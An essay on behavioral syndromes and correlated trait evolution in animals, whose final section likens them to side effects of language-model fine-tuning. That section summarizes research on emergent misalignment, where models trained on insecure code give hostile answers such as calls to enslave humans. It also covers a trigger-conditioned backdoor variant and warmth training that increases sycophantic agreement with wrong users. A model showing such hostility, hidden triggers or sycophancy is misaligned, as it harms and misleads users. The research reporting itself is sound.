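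The four matrices appeared to share three axes, meaning combinations of behaviors in which crickets differ genetically. On one, which resembles the usual boldness syndrome, crickets that moved more in the open arena also left the burrow sooner and reacted less to gecko scent. Another partly reverses that pattern, with crickets that reacted strongly to the scent leaving the burrow sooner. On the third, active explorers were slower to leave the burrow.

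The populations' average behavior differed mostly along one of the shared axes. The direction of greatest difference had a correlation of 0.85 with that axis, where 1 is perfect alignment. The populations also differed in how much genetic variation they had, and this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with another shared axis. Royauté and colleagues conclude that the syndrome has channeled the populations' evolution, as the constraint account predicts.

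Their strongest evidence comes from random mating. The average genetic correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.36 in the second laboratory generation and 0.38 in the third. If the correlations had come from linkage disequilibrium between genes on different chromosomes, random mating should have halved the average to about 0.18. The credible interval for the third generation was 0.23 to 0.53, which excludes that value.

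### How strong is the cricket evidence?

The claim that the populations share a syndrome rests on a failure to find a difference. Royauté and colleagues did not reject shared axes of genetic variation because the populations' G matrices differed no more than expected by chance. Imprecise estimates would have given the same result even if the matrices differed. A G matrix for seven traits contains 28 variances and covariances, and the study had fewer than 240 crickets per population to estimate them. When the researchers compared the axis with the most genetic variation in each population, only two of the six pairs of populations were strongly aligned.

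Chance could also explain the alignments more easily than the published probabilities suggest. Those probabilities assume that all seven measures matter. But three of them (the time to leave the burrow, the distance moved in the open arena and the distance moved near gecko scent) account for almost all of the three shared axes and of the difference in average behavior, probably because their variances were much larger than those of the other four. Hansen and Houle warn that when traits are on different scales, some can dominate a G matrix for no biological reason.

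If only three measures matter, a random direction has a 45 percent chance of matching at least one of three perpendicular axes at 0.85 or better. Two random directions have a 30 percent chance of matching each other at 0.7 or better, so two strong matches among six pairs of populations is about what chance would produce.

Similar selection in all four places could also have produced a shared syndrome. Royauté and colleagues consider this unlikely because some of the populations are more than 1,500 kilometers apart and differ in climate, predators and parasites. They add that the best-aligned populations were far apart, whereas similar selection should have made neighbors the most alike. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody measured selection on the combinations of behaviors, and a cricket that explores widely might benefit from leaving its burrow quickly wherever it lives.

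Random mating avoids this problem, but the researchers did not breed replicate lines, so they could not tell whether other crickets from the same populations would have given the same result. They say the finding is not conclusive on its own. The last generation also contained only 163 crickets, divided among four populations.

Averaging the absolute values of the correlations creates another difficulty, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If every true correlation had fallen to 0.18 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the average would appear to be about 0.28, which is inside the interval that Royauté and colleagues report. The random-mating result still favors a lasting genetic link over one that decays quickly, but it doesn't exclude a substantial contribution from linkage disequilibrium.

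The autonomies of the four populations ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, below the average of 0.67 across species, but this difference may not reflect more constraint. Unequal variances reduce average autonomy even when traits are uncorrelated. For instance, two uncorrelated traits with variances of 1 and 9 have an average autonomy of 0.6. Dochtermann and Dingemanse adjusted for this effect, but the methods section of the cricket study describes no such adjustment.

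The links may also differ between males and females. *Activity‐aggression behavioural syndromes exist in males but not in females* reported that more active males of another field cricket, *Teleogryllus emma*, were also more aggressive, but found no such syndrome in females. The paper suggests that genetic correlations may differ between the sexes, though females of this species may fight too little to show a correlation. Royauté and colleagues adjusted for differences in average behavior between males and females but estimated one G matrix for both, so their estimate would not show whether genetic correlations differ between the sexes.

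### Rapid change in a freshwater isopod

The freshwater isopod *Asellus aquaticus*, a small relative of the woodlouse that usually lives among reeds, provides evidence that genetic links between behaviors can change quickly. *Contemporary Parallel Diversification, Antipredator Adaptations and Phenotypic Integration in an Aquatic Isopod* describes two Swedish lakes where larger water plants replaced plankton as the main plant life, starting in 1987 in one lake and 2000 in the other. Isopods then colonized the lake beds, where they evolved into a smaller, paler form.

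Karlsson Green and colleagues, in *Rapid changes in genetic architecture of behavioural syndromes following colonization* (2016), raised the reed and lake-bed forms of the isopod under the same conditions and estimated the genetic covariances between their behaviors, which differed between the forms. Because the conditions were the same, the difference is unlikely to be a direct reaction to habitat. Harris, Eroukhmanoff and colleagues had earlier found, in *Changes in behavioural trait integration following rapid ecotype divergence*, that behaviors were more often correlated in isopods from the reeds.

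Karlsson Green and colleagues interpret the change as a response to new selection, probably from different predators. It could also be the result of genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are, which is strongest when only a few animals start a population. But drift would be unlikely to change the G matrix in the same way in two separate lakes. *Evolution and stability of the G-matrix* (2011) found that the matrices for size, color and shape were closely similar in isopods of the same form from both lakes, but differed somewhat between the two forms. This supports selection on those traits, though behavior could have changed for another reason.

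A rapid change in a G matrix also doesn't rule out pleiotropy. Suppose one gene affects both boldness and activity, and selection eliminates all but one of its variants. The gene still affects both behaviors, but individuals no longer differ in it, so it stops contributing to the correlation. The isopods may have changed this way, since genetic variation in their body traits fell substantially in the new habitat.

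The isopod and cricket results therefore conflict less than they appear to. The isopod results show that genetic covariances between behaviors can change within decades. These covariances did not clearly differ between distant cricket populations, but the study had limited power to detect a moderate difference.

### Watching the G matrix over 50 and 100 generations

Researchers can test how well a G matrix predicts evolution by measuring it in a population and then letting that population evolve. Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, did this with the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They raised the salt concentration around three replicate populations over 35 generations and then kept it high for 15 more. They measured body size and how often worms made each of the six possible switches between moving forward, moving backward and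 staying still. Because nematodes survive freezing, the researchers could revive the ancestors and test them too.

In the ancestral population, a single combination of the seven traits accounted for 76 percent of the genetic variation in high salt. Based on the published values, the populations evolved in a direction about 15 degrees away from that combination, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Individual traits were harder to predict. Some evolved in the opposite direction from the selection acting on them, and some changed differently in different replicates. In worm movement, then, correlated responses can outweigh direct selection on a single behavior.

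Walter and McGuigan (2023) note in *Predicting the future*, a commentary on the experiment, that adaptation reduced variation along the main axis but did not change which traits the axis combined. They cite a meta-analysis in which genetic variation predicted about 40 percent of the differences between plant populations, but also cases in which evolution did not follow the G matrix. It is still unknown whether new mutations would restore the variation that selection removed.

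The same ancestral worms provide evidence on how long a G matrix keeps its structure. In *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence*, Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2023) kept populations in an unchanging environment for another 100 generations and tracked the genetics of three of them. The worms' average movement stayed the same, but the genetic links between its components changed. The main axis of genetic variation was still close to the ancestral one in two of the three populations after 50 generations, but in none of them after 100.

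Drift was enough to explain this change, although each population contained about 10,000 worms. A genetic correlation can therefore weaken or change even if selection never acts against it. It is also harder to infer selection from a difference in G matrices alone, since drift may have made two populations' matrices diverge while their average behavior stayed the same.

### Breeding for one behavior

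Selection experiments test correlated responses most directly, because researchers decide which behavior to select. If they select only for aggression, and aggression and boldness have equal heritable variances, boldness should change *r* times as much as aggression. In the first row of the table above, boldness changed by 0.2 and aggression by 0.5, and the ratio of these changes equals the correlation of 0.4.

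In great tits, a well-known example, fast explorers also tend to be bolder and more aggressive. *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity* describes how researchers bred one line of fast, bold birds and another of slow, shy ones. *Personality traits differentially affect components of reproductive success* gives the realized heritability of early exploration as 54 percent, plus or minus 5. Realized heritability is the share of the parents' difference from the average that appears in their offspring. If breeders choose parents that score 10 points above average, the offspring should score about 5.4 points above it.

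A high heritability shows that exploration responds to selection, but not that selecting for exploration changes other behaviors. Showing that requires the selected lines to diverge in a behavior that breeders ignored when choosing parents. If breeders chose birds for both exploration speed and boldness, a difference in both would be a direct response. A difference in aggression would be better evidence of a correlated response.

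The genes that affect exploration may have different effects at different ages in a bird's life. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* found that the heritability of exploration in wild great tits fell rapidly during their first year, and that the genetic correlation between exploration at different ages was low. Selection on young birds may therefore change adult exploration less than the high early heritability suggests. A genetic correlation between exploration and another behavior could also exist at one age but not another.

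Estimates of genetic correlations can be very uncertain, as they are for red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* describes a selection experiment on fear of humans, which had a heritability of only 0.17. The genetic correlation between this fear and how often birds explored in a test with an aerial predator was −0.65, with a standard error of 0.34. This suggests that breeding less fearful birds would also produce birds that explore more after a threat, but the true correlation could be close to zero. The genetic correlation between fear of humans and the distance birds moved in an open arena at four weeks old was −0.18, with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

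The most famous experiment of this kind began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. In each generation, breeders selected the foxes that showed the least fear and aggression toward people. Later generations sought human contact, whined for attention and wagged their tails. Some also had floppy ears, spotted coats or curled tails. Belyaev regarded these features as correlated responses to selection for tameness. They became the main experimental support for the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that supposedly appear together in domesticated mammals.

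Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes for decades, and found that spotted coats and other supposed effects of the experiment were already present in farm foxes. Drift and inbreeding could have made such traits more common in a small breeding population without any genetic link to tameness. Lord and colleagues also argued that biologists had never agreed on which traits belong to the syndrome.

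The dispute does not affect the finding that tameness responds to selection, but the foxes are weaker evidence for a behavioral syndrome than their fame suggests. Breeders selected against both fear and aggression toward people, so the decline of both does not show that reducing one reduced the other. To separate correlated responses from drift, researchers need several lines selected in the same way and several unselected lines. If the same unselected trait changes in every selected line and in none of the unselected lines, drift is an unlikely explanation.

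Even then, a correlated response would not distinguish pleiotropy from linkage disequilibrium, because either can produce one in the first few generations. Dochtermann and Dingemanse propose selecting against the correlation, for example by breeding animals that are very aggressive but very shy. Suppose the genetic correlation starts at 0.9 and selection is +0.5 on aggression and −0.5 on boldness. If pleiotropy causes the correlation, aggression should rise by about 0.05 per generation, or 0.15 after three. If linkage disequilibrium between genes on different chromosomes causes it, the correlation should halve each generation, and aggression should rise by about 0.05, then 0.28, then 0.39, for a total of about 0.71. These figures ignore the changes that selection would make to the G matrix, but the difference is large enough for an experiment to detect.

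Royauté and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment of this kind on wild radish, in which Conner and colleagues found that two flower parts evolved independently and rapidly even though pleiotropy linked them strongly. A genetic correlation that survives random mating may therefore still break down when selection acts against it.

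## Are the two accounts rivals, or two stages of one process?

Selection for a combination of behaviors could produce a mechanism that later makes those behaviors hard to separate. The adaptive account would then explain how a syndrome began, and the constraint account would explain why it persists after the conditions that favored it have changed.

### How an adaptation could become a constraint

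In the earlier example of correlational selection, bold, aggressive animals and shy, peaceful ones had a fitness of 1.2, while mismatched animals had a fitness of 0.8. But shuffling kept producing mismatched young. When the correlation between boldness and aggression among newborns is 0.19, about 41 percent of them are mismatched, and average fitness is only 1.04.

Now suppose a mutation makes offspring inherit the bold and aggressive variants as a unit. Every animal with the unit has a fitness of 1.2, about 16 percent above average, so the mutation spreads. If another mutation joins the shy and peaceful variants, and something keeps both kinds of animal in the population, mismatched animals will eventually disappear.

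Then conditions change, so that mismatched animals have a fitness of 1.2 and matched ones 0.8. In the original population, one round of the new selection followed by random mating would eliminate the correlation. In the population with joined variants, every animal now has a fitness of 0.8, and selection cannot raise it until a new mutation or a rare exchange between the two units produces a mismatched animal.

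This argument requires suitable mutations, and selection that favors the same combination of traits long enough to spread them. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* simulates populations in which the best values of several traits change over generations. New mutations evolved to have correlated effects on two traits when the best values of those traits changed together, but not when they changed independently. This result depends on interactions between genes, which allow evolution in some genes to change the effects of mutations in others.

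Disuse could make the constraint worse. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* simulates a response that an organism needs only under certain conditions. While those conditions were absent, the response deteriorated faster if the genetic links between traits could evolve than if they were fixed.

Theorists disagree about how readily selection builds such links. According to *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, correlational selection can reshape the effects of mutations fairly quickly in some models, for example when mutations are frequent, but only under restrictive conditions in others. In flies, the changes in wing shape that development produces most readily are also the ones that distinguish species. Development may have channeled the wings' evolution, or long-lasting correlational selection may have shaped both development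 and the differences between species. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* treats the question as unresolved.

### Hormones as adaptation and constraint

McGlothlin and Ketterson (2008) apply similar reasoning to hormones in *Hormone-mediated suites as adaptations and evolutionary constraints*. A hormone-mediated suite is a set of traits that depend on the same hormone. Sharing a hormone is useful when the traits need to change together, for instance at the start of a breeding season. But if selection on one trait changes the amount of the hormone, the other traits change too, which may help or harm the animal.

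McGlothlin and Ketterson argue that correlational selection can preserve a suite of traits or change which traits belong to it. If two traits are beneficial together, selection should favor individuals in which both respond to the hormone, but if the combination is harmful, it should favor individuals in which one trait has stopped responding.

Testosterone implants showed that dark-eyed juncos have such a suite, but they did not show that selection favors the combination. According to the McGlothlin Lab's *Evolutionary physiology*, testosterone production is under stabilizing selection, meaning that males near an intermediate level do best, and this should keep the traits together. But the intermediate level could be a compromise between the level best for song and the level best for parental care. Selection would then maintain the hormone level without favoring the link between the traits.

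Selection can also uncouple traits that share a hormone. *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly* describes work on the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, in which one hormonal system controls both wing pattern and the time spent as a pupa. The two traits are strongly genetically correlated, but each also has heritable variation of its own, and researchers uncoupled them by selecting against the correlation.

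### Supergenes

Both accounts apply most clearly to supergenes, groups of neighboring genes that offspring inherit as a block. Many supergenes depend on an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its two copies of each chromosome line up and swap matching segments, a process called recombination. If only one copy has the inversion, the genes along that stretch run in opposite orders on the two copies. A single swap inside the stretch leaves chromosomes with some genes missing and others duplicated, and eggs or sperm that carry them rarely produce surviving young. Nearly all surviving offspring therefore inherit the stretch intact.

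Male ruffs, wading birds that gather at display grounds, come in three kinds. Independents are large and aggressive and defend small courts. Satellites temporarily ally with them and join in their courtship displays. Faeders are small, look like females and sneak matings. According to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*, an inversion containing at most 125 genes determines which kind a male becomes. Independents have two copies of the original arrangement. Satellites and Faeders each have one original copy and one inverted copy, but Satellites have a different version of the inverted copy from Faeders.

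The inversion may benefit males, but females inherit it too. Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues (2022), in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, followed 186 captive females over three years. Females with the Faeder inversion laid fewer and smaller eggs, and fewer of their young survived. In the time an Independent female would lay 100 eggs and raise about 25 young, a Satellite female would raise about 16 and a Faeder female about 3. The Faeder estimate is imprecise (credible interval 0.5 to 16) because the study had only 20 Faeder females. Embryos with two inverted copies die, so when both parents carry the inversion, they also lose about a quarter of their young.

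Giraldo-Deck and colleagues calculated that, for the Faeder inversion to persist despite these losses, each Faeder male must fertilize about three times as many eggs as each Independent male. They did not measure whether Faeder males in the wild do so. If the males do, selection maintains the combination because it benefits males, as the adaptive account requires, while the inversion prevents females from losing the parts that harm them, as the constraint account requires. In that case, a random-mating test would support the constraint account even though measurements of males' fitness would support the adaptive one.

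The white-throated sparrow, a North American songbird, has a still larger supergene. Inversions covering more than 100 million DNA letters suppress recombination across most of one chromosome, according to *Contrasting population genetic patterns within the white-throated sparrow genome (Zonotrichia albicollis)*. These inversions distinguish birds with white head stripes from birds with tan ones. Beekman and Jordan (2017), in *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights*, describe how the two kinds coexist. White males are more aggressive, seek matings in neighboring territories and provide less care for their young. They usually pair with tan females, which make up for the missing care. Tan males usually pair with white females, which don't make up for missing care, so these males have to stay and help. The two strategies produce equal numbers of young.

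Locking variants together also has a long-term disadvantage, as *Dynamic molecular evolution of a supergene with suppressed recombination in white-throated sparrows* explains. Without recombination, selection has difficulty removing harmful mutations while keeping the useful variants beside them, so the harmful mutations can accumulate.

Supergenes are weaker evidence that adaptation came first and constraint followed. The ruff inversion arose about 3.8 million years ago, and *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection* proposes that the three kinds of male differ largely because of beneficial changes that accumulated in the separate versions of the chromosome. The Satellite version appeared only about 500,000 years ago, when the original and inverted chromosomes exchanged material through rare double crossovers. Much of the adaptation in the ruff may therefore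 have come after the inversion.

The inversion may not be the only link between the ruff's behaviors. In *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, Loveland, Zemella and colleagues link differences in testosterone and related hormones to one gene inside the supergene. If that gene affects several behaviors through these hormones, pleiotropy would connect those behaviors even without an inversion.

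### Changes within individuals

Many measured correlations between behaviors may not be behavioral syndromes. *Correlated behavioural plasticities* (Sheehy and Laskowski, 2023) cites reviews that put the average repeatability of behavior at about 0.37 and the average correlation between behaviors at about 0.20. Most variation in behavior therefore occurs within individuals. By the formula given earlier, a within-individual correlation of 0.32 would produce the average correlation of 0.20 in single measurements, even without a syndrome.

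High variation within individuals does not prove that this happens, because some of it is measurement error or random fluctuation, which need not be correlated. But studies that separate variation within individuals from variation between them have found such cases. *Effect of Warming on Personality of Mosquitofish (Gambusia affinis) and Medaka Fish* found no between-individual correlation distinguishable from zero, and changes within individuals produced the overall correlations. *Early‐life diet composition affects phenotypic variation of correlated animal personality traits* reports the same for docility and breathing rate in fledgling birds. By contrast, *Disparate behavioral types in wild and reared juveniles of gilthead seabream* found between-individual correlations of 0.58 between exploration and sociability and 0.65 between exploration and activity in young seabream.

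Behaviors can be tightly connected without being permanent features of an individual, as in the African cichlid *Astatotilapia burtoni*, which Beekman and Jordan discuss. Dominant males are aggressive and swim fast, while subordinate males are submissive and swim slowly. When a male's rank changes, he rapidly switches from one set of behaviors to the other.

Changes in an animal's condition could have a similar effect. In models of state-dependent behavior, an internal state such as energy reserves influences what an animal does. Sheehy and Laskowski report that Dochtermann (2023) extended these models to more than one behavior. Feedback is positive if bold feeding increases a fish's reserves and larger reserves make it bolder, and negative if a well-fed fish takes fewer risks and its reserves then fall. Even modest feedback can make changes in two behaviors correlated, and the type of feedback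 affects the strength and sign of the correlation. Knowing that two behaviors compete for the same energy would therefore not be enough to predict how they vary together.

### Correlated plasticities

Sheehy and Laskowski define correlated plasticities as a correlation, across individuals, between the amount of change in one behavior and the amount of change in another. Suppose three fish smell a predator and reduce their activity by 10, 40 and 70 percent. If they also reduce their aggression by 10, 40 and 70 percent, in the same order, their plasticities are correlated. If all three reduce their aggression by 40 percent, both behaviors have fallen, but the plasticities are not correlated.

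A trade-off between two responses should make them negatively correlated, because an animal that put more into one would have less left for the other. Sheehy and Laskowski cite a meta-analysis that found the opposite in tadpoles facing predators. Tadpoles that changed their behavior more also tended to change their body form more.

Correlated plasticities could also be an early stage in the evolution of a syndrome. If one cue repeatedly changes two behaviors together, and the combination is beneficial, selection may favor animals that show it even without the cue. Sheehy and Laskowski cite the sticklebacks exposed to trout as an example of this coordinated change, but the example is doubtful support because selective killing probably contributed to the correlation in those fish.

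A more direct test found no correlated plasticities among individuals. Singh and Bhat (2026), in *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, kept 42 wild-caught fish in clear water for a month and another 42 in water clouded with clay. They tested every fish in both kinds of water, on two days. They measured how long each fish took to leave a shelter, how much of an open area it explored and how often it attacked its reflection.

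Individuals differed in how much they changed, but those that changed one behavior more did not reliably change another more. The only behavioral syndrome was in the fish from clear water, where more active individuals left the shelter sooner (activity and boldness had a correlation of 0.38). In the fish from cloudy water, aggression and the time taken to leave the shelter tended to rise and fall together within individuals (a correlation of 0.26).

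These results do not rule out correlated plasticities in zebrafish. Even if Singh and Bhat had measured each fish's changes perfectly, a sample of 42 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.42 or stronger. Two trials in each kind of water gave only a rough measure of those changes, and in 46 percent of the boldness trials, the fish reached the five-minute limit and received the same score. They also tested every fish first in the water it was used to, so the effect of changing the water is hard to separate from that of being tested again.

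### Did the field rename old questions?

Beekman and Jordan object that research on animal personality mostly gives new names to questions that other fields already study. In their view, calling a white sparrow "bold" adds nothing to an explanation based on its genes, mating opportunities and partner's behavior. They also argue that some syndromes may be one behavior measured several times. A fast-moving animal leaves a shelter sooner, covers more ground and reaches a new object earlier, so it may score as bold, exploratory and active only because it is fast. This is a serious problem for studies that rely heavily on movement, including the cricket study, where two of the three most influential measures were distances moved.

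Bell (2017), in *There is no special sauce*, replies that researchers in the field ask why heritable differences in behavior persist when selection usually removes variation. Bell adds that they can measure these differences without assuming a particular cause, but agrees that describing the variation is the easy part and that they have concentrated too much on a few traits such as boldness.

Sih's reply, published alongside Bell's, describes a change in how researchers design experiments. A typical older study compared six groups of ten fish exposed to signs of a predator with six unexposed groups of ten different fish. This design could show that fish became less active on average, but not whether the most active fish in safety were also the most active in danger.

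The replies make a better case for the measurements than for the vocabulary. Beekman and Jordan accept that the field has improved the statistical tools for studying variation, but they think those tools belong to behavioral ecology and quantitative genetics. Regardless of which field the tools belong to, a correlation between behaviors still needs an explanation, unless it is an artifact of measuring the same thing twice.

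### Questions that remain

The two accounts conflict only as answers to the same question about the same level and time scale. For an individual, the question is whether it could change one behavior without the other if it had reliable information about its situation. A male cichlid that changes his behavior as a whole when his rank changes is clearly flexible, but he may still be unable to change his aggression alone.

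The question for a population is how quickly a genetic correlation would weaken if selection opposed it. A chromosomal inversion can keep genetic variants together for millions of years, while the cricket and isopod results suggest that ordinary syndromes may differ in how long they last.

The two accounts are still rivals in explaining the origin of the mechanism that links the traits. If selection for the combination produced the mechanism, the correlation should have appeared first, and related species that never benefited from the combination should lack the mechanism. If the mechanism came first, those species may have it too, and the combination may have become useful only later.

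Whether selection still favors the combination is a separate question, and researchers can answer it only by measuring the fitness of living animals, as they did with the turban snails.

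## Which behaviors shift together when a language model is trained?

Fine-tuning a language model on one behavior can also change others, which resembles the correlated responses breeders see when they select for a single trait.

### Fine-tuning compared with breeding

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. During fine-tuning, a program calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the example replies. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

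Suppose a model has only two weights. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the amounts by which the trained behavior would increase if each weight rose by one small unit, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the same amounts for another behavior. After one small step of training,

change in the trained behavior = step size × (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)

change in the other behavior = step size × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂).

If the *a* values are 3 and 4 and the *b* values are 4 and 3, the sums in brackets are 25 and 24, so the untrained behavior increases almost as much as the trained one. If the *b* values are 4 and −3, the second sum is zero and the untrained behavior does not change, even though both behaviors depend on both weights. The second sum corresponds to the heritable covariance *C* in the breeder's equation. Like predictions from a G matrix, this one is reliable only for a short time, because the *a* and *b* values change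 as the weights change.

The comparison with breeding is limited because fine-tuning changes a single model directly. Breeding changes which animals reproduce, so it needs heritable differences within a population. To find a true behavioral syndrome, researchers would have to compare many models that already differed.

A model has no biological fitness, so "adaptive" has to mean something else. It can mean that a change in behavior lowers the training loss, or that it serves the developer's aim. Suppose a company that wants accurate answers fine-tunes a model on replies from its best salespeople, who tend to exaggerate. Exaggerating lowers the loss because the examples contain exaggeration, but it works against the company's aim. A change can also do neither, if the examples have no bearing on the behavior and the developer would have preferred it unchanged.

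### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues introduced in a study first posted in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In these tasks, a user who seems to be a novice asks for simple code, and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it (co-author Evans, 2025, in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*).

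The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study. It also gave misaligned (hostile or harmful) answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence.

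There were only eight of these questions, and the researchers had selected them. According to a reader's comment on *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, the insecure-code model's rate was 5.7 percent on a wider set that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The rate was 5.2 percent for a "jailbroken" model, one that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These overall rates are close, but the two models behaved differently in another way. Evans reports that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so its hostile answers don't look like a general loss of restraint.

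Betley and colleagues also ran controls to find out what in the data mattered. Models gave essentially no misaligned answers when fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. A later result in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) weakens the second control. After training on the teaching version, the newer model GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when questions resembled the training prompts, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

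In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the user's request included a particular trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost never without it. Fine-tuning can thus make a model behave differently in different contexts, and a test without the trigger would miss the problem. But insecure code and hostile answers still appeared together. In this respect the model resembles the male cichlids whose behaviors all change together when their rank changes.

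Evans suggests that the harm spreads because insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than a well-meaning one, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious. Malice confined to coding would lower the loss just as well, but the training includes no examples of good behavior on other subjects to oppose the wider change. The trigger version does include good behavior, in the replies to requests without the trigger, and its harm stayed confined to requests with the trigger. If Evans is right, the hostile answers are a side effect of the change that lowers the loss, and they clearly don't help anyone who wanted to change only the model's code.

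Researchers have since produced similar shifts with other data. Evans describes a model fine-tuned on number sequences in which figures with bad associations, such as 666, recurred. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* describes follow-up experiments in which training on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance led Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen model to give misaligned answers 18 to 39 percent of the time. When the coding version of that model was trained on insecure code, only 6 percent of its answers were misaligned, and a third were incoherent.

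*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* questions whether these models are malicious. It repeated the GPT-4o fine-tuning and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world. The model answered that it would make kindness mandatory and build a network of "empathy centers". GPT-4o would not normally talk this way, but the answer is not sinister. A single rate of misaligned answers may not show whether fine-tuning made a model malicious or just less filtered.

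### Warmth and accuracy

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad code, which can make its answers hostile, but many want their models to be friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making models friendlier worsens their other behavior. They fine-tuned five models, from one with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, on 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations, after GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a warmer style. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to show empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while leaving every factual detail unchanged.

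The warm models then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They made more errors than the originals on all four:

| Task | Increase in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase in error rate was 7.43 percentage points after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, and the relative increase was about 60 percent. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When a user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', mostly because they agreed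 with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The increase reported in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Three of the models were also fine-tuned to be "cold", using the same conversations rewritten to be blunt and neutral. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself make a model inaccurate. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

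One weakness of the study is that Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had survived. If the rewriting had introduced errors into 2 percent of the replies, a sample of 50 would have included none of the faulty ones about a third of the time. The drop in accuracy would then be partly a direct response to training on inaccurate examples, just as the decline of aggression in Belyaev's foxes was a direct response to selection. But errors in a few percent of the examples seem unlikely to explain the whole drop, particularly its dependence on the user's mood.

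If the rewriting did preserve the facts, this is a harmful carryover. A validating tone suits a conversation about a user's feelings, but the warm models also accommodate users who are wrong about medicine. The examples did not encourage errors, so the inaccuracy does not lower the loss in any obvious way, and it is a problem for a developer who wants a model to be both warm and accurate. However, warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training did not shift every behavior.

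### Answer length and the apparent cure

A correlated response is hard to interpret if the training examples differ from the controls in more than the intended behavior. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *An Emergent Mirage* when they tried to switch emergent misalignment on and off. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again, and repeatedly asked it the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment.

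Training on risky advice made the model give misaligned answers, as in earlier work. Rao and colleagues then trained it on safe answers that were much longer than the risky ones. The rate of misaligned answers fell sharply after 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. When they noticed the difference in length and corrected it, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

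The experiment shows that a superficial difference between two sets of examples can look like a lasting change in a model's character. The title suggests that emergent misalignment is an illusion, but the experiment reproduced the original shift. The length control bears mainly on how quickly that shift reverses and whether it returns. The experiment used only one model, and its detailed results cover only financial advice.

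### Eight behaviors measured separately

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviors separately, because asking only whether an answer is misaligned cannot show which behaviors shift together. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets, making 104 combinations, and tested them with 3,202 questions. The data included insecure code, wrong mathematics, sycophantic replies, and bad advice on subjects from car repair to law. To avoid counting what a model had been taught directly, they removed test questions on the same subject as its training data.

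They also fine-tuned the models on benign versions of the data. For 12 of the 13 sets, the benign version kept the prompts and replaced the bad answers with good ones, but the secure version of the insecure code set shared few of its prompts.

The table gives each shift as a fraction of how much worse the behavior could have become. If a model deceived 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterward, its deception rose by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the shift is 0.5. The last column gives the correlation, across the 104 combinations, between the shift in each behavior and the average shift in all of them, after the researchers removed differences between data sets.

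| Behavior | Shift after harmful data | Shift after benign data | Correlation with average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods (hallucination) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
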